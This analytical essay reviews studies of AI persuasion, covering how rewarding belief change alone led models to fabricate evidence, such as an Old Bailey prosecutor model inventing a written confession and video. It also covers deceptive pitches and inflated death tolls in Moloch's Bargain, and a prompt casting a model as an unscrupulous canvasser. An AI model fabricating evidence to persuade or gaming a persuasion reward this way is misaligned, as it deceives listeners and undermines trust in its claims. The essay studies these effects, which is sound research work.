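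The differences in false claims reflect how readily each model states falsehoods as well as how accurate it can be. A model given permission to invent evidence may make false claims that it could have identified as false. This applies to Claude's 40.7% too, and a different prompt might have produced a much lower figure for any of the three models. The experiment can't show how much less persuasive each model would have been if it had made only true claims.

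*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on British political issues, without inviting them to lie. Each model had an information prompt like the one that worked best in the 2025 study. Across the first two experiments, the models had an average effect of 13.9 points, well above that of any group of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. A strategy of making many claims therefore doesn't make every model equally inaccurate.

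### What greater capability changes

Greater capability could increase or decrease the amount of persuasion a model loses by being accurate. A model that knows more can find better true arguments, so it can persuade more while staying highly accurate. But it may also become better at inventing plausible evidence, which would make it more persuasive when accuracy isn't required. If the second effect is larger, the loss could grow even as accurate persuasion improves.

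In the 2025 results for commercial models, GPT-4.5 lost about two percentage points of accuracy for each point of persuasion gained from the information prompt and Grok-3 lost ten, with both versions of GPT-4o in between. These ratios are imprecise because the gains in persuasion were small. Even so, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are the two largest of these models by outside estimates, so their ratios should have been closer if capability alone determined how steep the tradeoff was.

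Developers' choices fit the evidence better. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when post-training was the same, whereas commercial models with different post-training varied widely on both. This suggests that a capable persuader can be highly accurate, but it doesn't show how much persuasiveness is lost by requiring accuracy. To estimate how that loss changes with capability, researchers would need to test small and large models with and without an accuracy requirement. Costello and colleagues compared the two conditions only for GPT-4o.

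## How rewarding belief change alone teaches a model to make things up

Developers choose what to reward in post-training. The simplest reward for a persuader is the change in the listener's belief, and current training methods use it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reward a model after every turn for shifting a simulated listener's answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it has become more open to the proposal. None of the questions is about whether the persuader told the truth. The trained model, with only 4 billion parameters, won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best of five ordinary models.

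### Goodhart's law applied to persuasion

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people target it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized replies for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose, then fell.

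Goodhart's law applies to persuasion only when belief change stands in for some other goal. For a campaign that wants votes by any means, belief change is the goal itself, and a model that lies to achieve it still serves that goal. A developer who wants to win people over with good evidence is using belief change as a proxy. The proxy works well enough while persuaders differ mainly in how well they argue, but it fails once a model learns to change beliefs with invented evidence too.

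A model's possible replies to a listener vary in both accuracy and persuasiveness. Training that rewards only belief change makes the most persuasive replies more frequent. If those replies are less accurate than the others, average accuracy falls, even though accuracy is not part of the reward.

This condition has an exact form. Write *r* for the belief change that a reply produces and *a* for its accuracy. A standard idealization of training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(θ*r*), where θ is the strength of selection, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. As θ increases, average accuracy changes at this rate:

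d(average *a*) / dθ = Cov(*a*, *r*)

The covariance on the right is negative if the model's more persuasive replies currently tend to be less accurate. As long as it stays negative, accuracy falls as selection for persuasion gets stronger. Accuracy stays the same if the covariance is zero and rises if it is positive.

The covariance can be negative even if true and false claims of the same strength are equally convincing. Suppose 90% of a model's drafts rest on a real fact that moves the listener by one to three points, and 10% rest on an invented fact that moves the listener by four. A real fact that moved the listener by four points would be just as persuasive, but there isn't one. A system that sends the most persuasive of 12 drafts will therefore send an invented fact whenever any draft contains one, which happens 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²).

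Accuracy need not fall if inventing things adds nothing to the reward and the model writes strong true claims as often as strong false ones. If real and invented facts in the example were equally strong, the chosen reply would contain an invention 10% of the time, the same as before. Frequency matters because training can only strengthen replies that the model produces. An argument that combines three pieces of real evidence may persuade as well as a made-up statistic but still be reinforced less because the model seldom writes it.

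### How far choosing among drafts can go

Choosing among drafts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their reward model, is a mild form of this selection. Researchers usually measure how far selection moves a model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each reply the system sends, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection, then average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

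For a system that sends the best of *n* drafts, the usual formula is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this is an upper bound, though researchers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same reply twice, which is normal for all but very short replies.

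With 12 drafts, the bound is about 1.6 nats, and with 20 it is about 2.0. At those bounds, selection makes a typical sent reply about five or eight times as likely, respectively. Beirami and colleagues also show that the chosen reply can beat a fresh draft at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 92% for 12 drafts and 95% for 20. Their formula for the selected replies implies that no reply can become more than *n* times as likely as it was before selection. If a model would invent a signed confession once in 10,000 replies, choosing among 12 drafts cannot raise that above 12 in 10,000.

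In the British experiments, the system chose among drafts at every turn, so over a typical seven-turn conversation the bound adds up to about 11 nats. With human listeners, the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only about two percentage points, whereas in the hypothetical example the same amount of selection raised the share of replies with invented claims from 10% to 72%. Either the Llama drafts differed little in accuracy, or the reward model predicted that the less accurate ones would be only slightly more persuasive.

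Reinforcement learning has no such cap. It scores a model's replies and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The adjusted model then produces the next round of replies, so the changes compound. If each step raised the odds of a fabrication by 5%, a hundred steps would multiply them by about 130. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved models much further in nats than choosing among drafts did. But they warn against comparing the two methods in nats, because a model can drift a long way in directions that don't affect the reward.

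### Prosecutors rewarded for a juror's belief

The most direct test of reinforcement learning on belief change is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University. The researchers used criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a witness or document that the prosecutor cites but that isn't on the list is a fabrication. In an open-ended debate, it would be hard to tell whether a model had invented a claim or remembered an obscure one. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing.

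The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3 played the prosecutor. A larger Qwen model played the juror and output a probability of guilt after each of three arguments. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented and described wrongful convictions as a loss for the prosecution. But the reward was the same whether the evidence was real or invented, and whether the defendant was guilty or innocent.

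With the stubborn juror, both models reached an average belief shift of 0.86 after 100 training steps, up from 0.49 for the smaller model. The maximum shift is 0.90 for a juror who starts at 0.10. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six, and the models used over 25% more kinds of dishonest tactics per case.

Honest evidence might not have been enough. To move a rational juror from 10% to 59%, roughly the level the smaller model reached before training, the evidence must be about 13 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. To reach 96%, where both models ended up, it must be more than 200 times as likely. Some of the real cases probably weren't that strong, but training rewarded conviction equally in all of them.

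As this account predicts, the smaller model fabricated evidence more often after training with the stubborn juror, who was harder to convince with what was in the file. It did so in nearly all cases, compared with 73% after training with the neutral juror.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the trained model's first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its next argument, the model invented a handwritten note from one of the men: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented surveillance video from a pub, though all the trials date from 1913 or earlier. In a forgery case, the larger model kept inventing evidence after the juror had reached 92%, when there was little left to gain.

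The researchers also tested the models on two tasks outside the training, playing a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. In both roles, the trained models fabricated substantially more than the untrained ones, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

The same Qwen model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. Its instructions were to count only specific invented facts, such as a named person, a document or a date, and to leave out doubtful ones. PhD students who reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations agreed with 95% of them. This is limited support for the counts, because the students saw the verdicts before judging and none of the conversations came from a model trained on belief shift alone. Still, counting errors are unlikely to explain a rise from one fabrication to six.

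### Honest tactics that also worked

Wei and colleagues also looked at which tactics went with larger belief shifts. They used the checking model to look for 42 tactics in 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, and classed 31 of the tactics as legitimate and 11 as illegitimate. They then correlated each tactic with the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between cases and between combinations of model and prompt.

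Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations with success. Logical appeal also correlated positively, as did anchoring, which means giving the listener an early reference point to judge by. This suggests that the game could be won honestly, and that training on belief shift could have strengthened logical argument instead. But the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so training could strengthen whichever ones the models found most easily.

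The correlations don't establish that any of these tactics moved the juror. The prosecutor saw the juror's stated belief after each argument, so that belief may have partly shaped the tactics. In the forgery case, for example, the prosecutor declared guilt at least 98% likely only after the juror had reached 92%. An argument that invents a document may also sound more certain throughout, and the juror may be responding to that certainty instead. The growth of fabrication during training is better evidence that fabrication worked on this juror, because training strengthens the behavior that raises the score.

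### Whether the models recognized their fabrications

A model that makes up a claim may be deceiving the listener, or it may not have noticed that the claim has no support. The difference matters because an instruction not to lie can only prevent fabrications that the model recognizes.

To separate the two, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at three points: before training, after 50 steps and after 100. They then asked the model at each of those points whether each claim was true of the case. In one version, the model saw only the case file and the claim. In the other, they returned the model to the trial just before the argument that contained the fabrication, and the judge interrupted to ask the question.

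When shown the same set of fabrications, models accepted more of them as true the longer they had trained. They also accepted more during the trial than outside it. But fabrications from late in training were easier to spot than early ones. The researchers conclude that the model is sometimes deceiving and sometimes failing to recognize that a claim is made up.

Their evidence that the models became worse at recognizing false claims could have other explanations. Every claim in the test was false, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would score the same as one that could no longer tell true claims from false ones. A model trained to convince a juror might also keep defending its claims when a judge asks about them during the trial. Either way, training on belief shift made the models' answers about their own claims less reliable, which is a problem for anyone hoping to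 catch fabrications by asking the model.

### Sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, for commercial and political success rather than belief change. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They based each text on a real product description, biography or article, with instructions to stay faithful to that source.

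For every source, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated audience members each chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 from short character sketches. The researchers then trained the writing model to imitate the winning messages. The table shows results from a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o flagged sales pitches that it judged deceptive, and speeches and posts that contained numbers that weren't in the source.

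| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Flagged messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Flagged messages increased in five of the six rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and were flagged less often. In one post about a bombing, a model trained this way raised the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

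The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports these changes as relative increases, which makes small numbers look large. For example, Qwen's deceptive pitches rose 40%, from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. The abstract also combines figures from different runs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales from the simpler version of the training beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the version in the table, and it sets Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same run.

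Deception can also explain little of the success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches. If all of those had won and the rest had won half the time, the model would have won 51.3% of comparisons, but it won 55.9%. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives 52.4%, compared with an actual 57.5%. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, a company could have discarded the flagged messages and kept most of the gain. In these tasks, the false content looks more like a by-product of training than a requirement for winning.

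The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' average gains in sales and votes were larger than with the first audience. Deceptive selling still increased, by 18% on average, but disinformation in speeches didn't change on average, and in posts it fell in three of the four runs. The larger gains in votes came without a matching rise in disinformation, which suggests that winning votes doesn't require falsehood.

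### Listeners that were models

These training experiments used a language model to judge persuasiveness, and language models can be poor substitutes for people. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models under sustained pressure came to assert that the Earth is flat. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that even trivial arguments changed the beliefs of two kinds of simulated listener built on language models, but not those of a third kind, whose beliefs followed an explicit probabilistic model. The ranking of persuaders, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, also changed with the listener. A model trained against one simulated listener may therefore learn tricks that work mainly on that listener.

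The Old Bailey juror's prompt warned that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but said that everything the prosecutor revealed was true. A juror following that instruction had to accept the handwritten confession as real. The prosecutor therefore risked nothing by fabricating evidence, and the reward for doing so was probably higher than it would have been with a human juror or a defense lawyer present.

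When El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training, the participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The gain in persuasiveness thus carried over from simulated buyers to people, but the researchers didn't test whether deceptive pitches did better than honest ones. The reward model in the British experiments learned from the reactions of human listeners, and using it also made the Llama models slightly less accurate. None of these studies used reinforcement learning with people as the listeners. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge, which would weaken the incentive to make things up.

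### A fault in the objective

These experiments are good evidence that a reward for belief change alone can produce fabrication, even when the prompt calls for honesty. They don't measure how much persuasiveness a model loses by staying accurate, because that reward doesn't train a prosecutor to be as persuasive as possible while remaining honest. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty for dishonest tactics, the models used fewer of them and still became more persuasive than before training.

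In theory, belief change and honesty are compatible. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also rewarded small models for how far they shifted a simulated listener's beliefs. They based the task on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory where a sender decides what information to reveal and the listener draws the correct conclusions from it. The sender can often gain by revealing only part of what it knows, without stating anything false. The Old Bailey prompts borrowed this framework, but the theory assumes that the sender cannot forge evidence, and nothing in the Old Bailey experiment prevented the model from doing so.

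An opponent can also change which replies are rewarded. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about a text. The judge, another model, could not see the text. For 20 generations, they kept the debating instructions that won most often and had a model write variations on them. Whether an answer was correct had no effect on this selection. Even so, judges were more often right when the debaters used the more successful instructions (a correlation of 0.89 in a run with ten questions).

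That correlation probably overstates the effect, because it includes a group of instructions that the researchers bred to be inept. Judge accuracy also doesn't measure whether each debater's claims are accurate. In another run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations, so having an opponent doesn't reliably keep lying from being rewarded. But the debates show that selecting only for persuasion doesn't always lead a listener away from the truth.

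Persuading honestly was unusually hard in the Old Bailey trials. Once a model acting as prosecutor had cited everything in the case file, it could offer new evidence only by inventing it. A model arguing about housing or taxes can draw on everything it learned in training. How strongly a reward for belief change pushes a model to fabricate therefore depends partly on how many good true claims it can still find.

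## Whether models run out of true things to say

A model arguing about housing or taxes may run short of true claims, even though it isn't limited to a fixed set of facts. David Rand, a computational social scientist at MIT who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News in December 2025 that he doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth. He said that a persuader that needs a huge number of facts will at some point "run out of good ones" and fill its "fact quota" with worse ones.

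This claim-volume account holds that persuasion grows with the number of claims a model makes, and that a model has only so many true and relevant claims to make. Once those run out, the claims it adds are weaker or invented. If so, false claims would accompany persuasion even if true ones would have worked just as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers this as one possible explanation that it still wants to explore. The evidence that persuasion grows with the number of claims is much stronger than the evidence that models run out of true and relevant ones.

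### What an extra claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They averaged the number of claims and people's opinions afterwards for each of the eight prompts in each experiment, then fitted a line to those averages. Because they had assigned the prompts at random, differences between listeners can't explain the slope. But the prompts differ in many ways besides the number of claims, and the information prompt, which always produced the most claims, strongly affects the fitted line. The correlation was 0.77, with a wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

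In a second analysis, the researchers predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. These predictions captured 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion overall and 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training. Those shares are large for a simple count, but they show only an association. A more capable model may both recall more facts and argue better with them.

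The slope also gives a rough check on particular results. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at 0.30 points per claim should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32, so most of it must have come from something other than the number of claims. The information prompt added 22 claims to Grok-3's conversations, for a predicted gain of 6.7 points, but Grok-3 gained only 2.8. GPT-4.5 added 14 claims, for a predicted gain of 4.2 points, and gained 5.0. The number of claims is a decent guide to which set-ups persuade best, but how much each claim persuades evidently varies between models.

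### A model held to human speed

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing volume directly. Its first version reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments about political opinion, each listener rated one of ten British policy positions, such as whether to keep the monarchy. A website then randomly matched the listener with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which.

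The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, much less than the AI did. They also took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly.

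In the second experiment, the researchers slowed some of the AI persuaders down to about 92 seconds and 51 words per message. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. That erased the AI's lead over 43 of the debaters, who had returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, leaving a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

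Listeners' ratings suggest that information was a large part of what the AI lost. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. But a 51-word message also has less room for reasoning, examples and replies to objections, and the wait between messages grew from under a second to a minute and a half. The experiment shows that the AI needs to write at length to beat the debaters, but not that length helped only by allowing more claims.

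The debaters' results suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as they did and was no more persuasive.

The gain from each additional claim also seems to shrink as the number of claims grows. With 25 fewer claims, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the slope from the earlier study. The researchers put claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds the same amount. Between 12 and 37 claims, a doubling added about 2.6 points. If that is right, a persuader that already makes thirty claims would gain little by adding ten more and lose little by dropping ten bad ones.

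Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. In the revised version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues repeat the calculation with accurate claims only, and the figure drops to 75%. If listeners responded only to true claims, the number of accurate claims should be the better predictor. The simplest reading is that listeners often couldn't tell true claims from false ones. However, both figures come from a small number of group averages. Any mistakes by the automated checker also add noise to the count of accurate claims but not to the total, which would by itself make accurate claims look like the worse predictor. An experiment that directly varies the false claims is needed to establish whether they contributed to persuasion.

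### The accuracy of the extra claims

The second step of the account is about marginal accuracy, the accuracy of the claims a model adds when someone pushes it to say more. The British data provide a first estimate. An average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about 4.7 accurate and 0.9 inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations had 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, or about 15.8 accurate and 6.8 inaccurate. About 35% of the 16.9 extra claims were therefore inaccurate, or 34% using the slightly different figures in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues.

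The extra claims were therefore about twice as likely to be inaccurate as the ordinary ones. Still, nearly two-thirds of the extra claims were accurate, and the number of accurate claims more than tripled, so "running out" is too strong a description.

This calculation has a serious weakness, because it compares averages of different conditions. The overall average includes small open models that the most persuasive set-ups would hardly ever use, so the model that made the first 5.6 claims is often not the model that made the other 17. The third British experiment gives a fairer comparison, because the same four models argued both with and without the information prompt. The table repeats the calculation for each model.

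| Model | Accuracy without the information prompt | Extra claims with it | Accuracy of the extra claims | Accurate claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% | 8.0 | 82% | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 18.4 | 54% | 17.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 14.0 | 66% | 16.1 |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 22.3 | 29% | 15.9 |

These figures are rough because the published accuracy is an average of each conversation's share of accurate claims, and multiplying it by the average number of claims gives only an approximate count. The calculation also assumes that the information prompt added new claims without changing the original ones, but it probably changed all of them.

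In the last column, the three models that made the most claims all have 16 or 17 accurate ones per conversation, though their total claims range from 22 to 35. Grok-3 made 13 more claims than GPT-4.5, but its number of accurate claims was no higher. A limit on the number of true claims available would produce this pattern, but so could coincidence, and the researchers didn't set out to look for a limit.

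If the account is right, making a model accurate should make it only a little less persuasive. Suppose an editor deleted the 6.8 inaccurate claims from one of the most persuasive conversations and left the other 15.8. The conversation would lose about 2 of its 15.9 points of persuasion at 0.30 points per claim, or about 1.3 at 2.6 points per doubling of the number of claims. Both estimates assume that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, and the loss would be smaller if it persuades less. But the model would have to identify the false claims, and whether it can depends on what it has run short of.

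### Three ways of running short

There may not be enough true claims that support the position. A prosecutor with a weak case has this problem, as does an advocate for most conspiracy theories. Knowing more would not help, because there are no more supporting facts to find.

A model may not have stored all the evidence that exists for its position. A small model, for example, may never have learned the findings of an obscure report on water infrastructure, even if they strongly support that position.

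Or the model may have stored the evidence but fail to recall it when needed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the part of the article that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without that context. Two of the questions reversed the direction of the article. For example, if the article started from Oasis and said the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reversed question asked which band played its first gig there.

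The strongest of the 13 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the share they couldn't recall to 11% or 12%. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

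That matters for persuasion because the information prompt calls for facts the listener is unlikely to know, most of which are rare. The test is stricter than a debate, however, because a persuader can choose which facts to use and needs each one in only one direction. A model that fails one of the four questions about a fact could still use that fact to make its point. But Wikipedia facts are better documented than many of the figures that come up in a political argument. The result makes recall a plausible bottleneck for a large model in a fast conversation, but doesn't show that it was the bottleneck in the British experiments.

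The three shortages call for different remedies:

| What runs short | Access to good sources | A larger model | Where accuracy should fall first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims in the world | Little help | Little help | Positions with thin evidence, for every model |
| Claims the model has stored | Helps | Helps | Positions whose evidence is little known, even if there is plenty of it |
| Claims the model can recall | Helps | Helps less than time to think | Little-known evidence again, mostly when the model must answer at once |

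Calderon and colleagues found the pattern in the third column within one family of open models, Google's Gemma 3. As the models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%. Failures of recall became more common, because larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. When models optimized for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

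The persuasion experiments fit limited storage for small models, since larger open models were more accurate with the same post-training. Storage is a poor explanation for the commercial models. Grok-3 is the largest of the four by outside estimates, but its extra claims were by far the least accurate. If the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in post-training, they started with the same stored facts, so a shortage of facts can't explain why the newer one was sometimes less accurate even when it made fewer claims.

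A shortage of true claims also doesn't explain why a model makes a false claim instead of stopping. Under the same information prompt, the older GPT-4o stopped at about 11 claims, while Grok-3 made 35. The number of claims a model makes and how confident it must be to make one depend on its prompt and post-training, so running out of true claims doesn't make false ones inevitable.

### Long answers that aren't trying to persuade

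If models run short of reliable facts, their accuracy should fall as answers get longer, even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each answer into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and then Google. Accuracy fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

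The researchers tested three explanations. One was that an early error leads to later ones. They altered the first sentence of each biography, for example by giving a wrong birth date, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. Another explanation was that a long preceding text itself makes the model less accurate. But a 200-word passage on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life.

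The remaining explanation was what they call facts exhaustion, which is the same idea as Rand's fact quota. They compared 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's early life, with 400 words split between two topics. Across the same pairs of topics, the split answers were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate, so writing more about one topic did lower accuracy.

The effect is small compared with the losses in the persuasion experiments, and accuracy doesn't fall quite as it would if the model were running out of true things to say. Assuming the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, accuracy was about 90% in the second hundred words and about 89% in the next three hundred, so almost all of the drop came at the start. The pattern by sentence is similar. Accuracy was 97% in the first sentence, 92% in the second, and 91% on average across everything after the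 first. An opening sentence gives basics like a person's profession, and the model is most reliable on those. After that, GPT-4o could supply around 60 more facts per biography at close to constant accuracy.

Sixty facts in a biography are not equivalent to sixty claims in an argument, because Zhao and colleagues counted very small statements, including obvious ones, which the British researchers left out. A biographer can also use any fact about the person, whereas an advocate needs facts that favor one side. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that length alone lowered the newer GPT-4o's accuracy to 62% after 28 claims.

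### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

The most serious rival explanation is that the extra claims are more specific. A model that says child poverty has risen can be wrong in one way. If it adds the percentage, the years and the institute that published the figure, it can be wrong in three more. The information prompt asked for specific studies and expert opinions, so the model's claims may have been harder to get right from the first message on, even while it still had true things to say. The biographies don't rule this out, because 400 words on someone's early life probably contain more dates and place names than 200 words do.

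Listeners' objections may matter too, because the model has to answer whatever the other person raises as a conversation goes on. It may have plenty of facts about the two-child benefit cap but none about the particular case a listener brings up, and invent something to fit even though it has not run out of true things to say about the cap in general.

These explanations imply different remedies. If models run out of true things to say, having them make fewer claims or giving them more material should restore accuracy. If specificity is the problem, a model could make just as many claims and stay accurate by leaving out uncertain figures.

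Measuring accuracy by position in the conversation would do most to decide between the two explanations. If the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was running out of true things to say under the information prompt, its first nine claims should be about 78% accurate, as its claims were without the prompt, and the remaining 18 about 54%. If the prompt made every claim harder to get right, accuracy should be about 62% throughout. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted and rated the claims message by message, so their data could be used to test this, but the accuracy figures they report are averages over whole conversations.

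In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump AI's accuracy rose, which is evidence against models running out of true things to say. This is the only evidence of its kind so far, and the AI could search the web and sent only a few messages, so it may never have come close to running out.

A claim's position alone wouldn't settle the matter if later claims are also more specific, so researchers would need to score each claim for specificity. They would also need to compare conversations of equal length, because listeners decide when to stop. A cleaner experiment would randomly vary the number of claims, telling the same model to make 5, 10, 20 or 40 with the same instructions about detail, on issues with abundant evidence and issues with little. If models run out of true things to say, accuracy should hold steady up to some number of claims and then drop, and the drop should come sooner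 on issues with little evidence.

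## Whether false claims themselves persuade

Even if a model runs out of true claims and adds false ones, the false ones may not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues write that their main results fit two explanations equally well: inaccurate claims may have caused the gains in persuasion, or they may have been a byproduct of whatever did. A developer can remove the inaccurate claims with little loss of persuasiveness if they were a byproduct, but not if they caused the gains.

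### Replacing a true claim or adding a false one

How much persuasion a model loses by avoiding a false claim also depends on what it would say instead. If a true claim has persuasive effect *t* and a false claim has persuasive effect *f*, the model gains *f* − *t* by replacing a true claim with a false one, but gains *f* if it has no true claims left and would otherwise say nothing. So when true and false claims are equally persuasive, a model gains nothing by replacing one with the other, but still gains by inventing claims after it runs out of true ones.

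The table shows how much persuasion the most persuasive British conversations would lose without their 6.8 inaccurate claims, again assuming that a true claim adds 0.30 points.

| Effect of a false claim | Loss if true claims replace them | Loss if nothing replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 points (a gain) | 0 |
| Same as a true claim | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Twice a true claim | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
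| Three times a true claim | 4.1 points | 6.1 points |

The middle column applies where good evidence is plentiful, and the right-hand column where it is scarce. Most conspiracy theories belong in the right-hand column. This fits the finding by Costello and colleagues that a model arguing for these theories raised belief in them much less when it had to be truthful.

Listeners usually can't tell directly that a claim is false, so any persuasive advantage of false claims has to come from something listeners can perceive. Someone who invents a statistic can choose its size, its source and how neatly it answers the listener's objection, while an honest persuader has to use whatever the research found. But an invented claim can be less persuasive than a real one if it sounds implausible or the listener knows better.

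### Telling a model to make things up

The most direct test was part of the second British experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama 3.1 model to act as "an unscrupulous canvasser who specializes in deceptive persuasion" and to make up evidence whenever doing so seemed more persuasive than telling the truth. They compared its conversations with 1,840 participants to those of the same model under the information prompt. The deception prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that chance could explain (p = .157). The researchers take this as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a byproduct rather than a cause of persuasion.

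This is very weak evidence, because accuracy under the two prompts differed by only 2.51 percentage points. Conversations under the information prompt averaged about nine claims in that experiment, and even with ten claims, that difference amounts to a quarter of one claim. If a false claim added 0.60 points of persuasion and a true one added 0.30, replacing a quarter of a claim would add less than 0.08 points. The standard error of the comparison, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, was 0.51 points. The researchers would have needed about 1.3 million participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small gain.

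The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.74 points to a gain of 0.28, so the result is compatible with false claims being much more persuasive than true ones. If replacing a quarter of a true claim with a false one produced the 0.28-point gain, a whole false claim would be worth about 1.1 points more than the true claim it replaced, or nearly five times as much.

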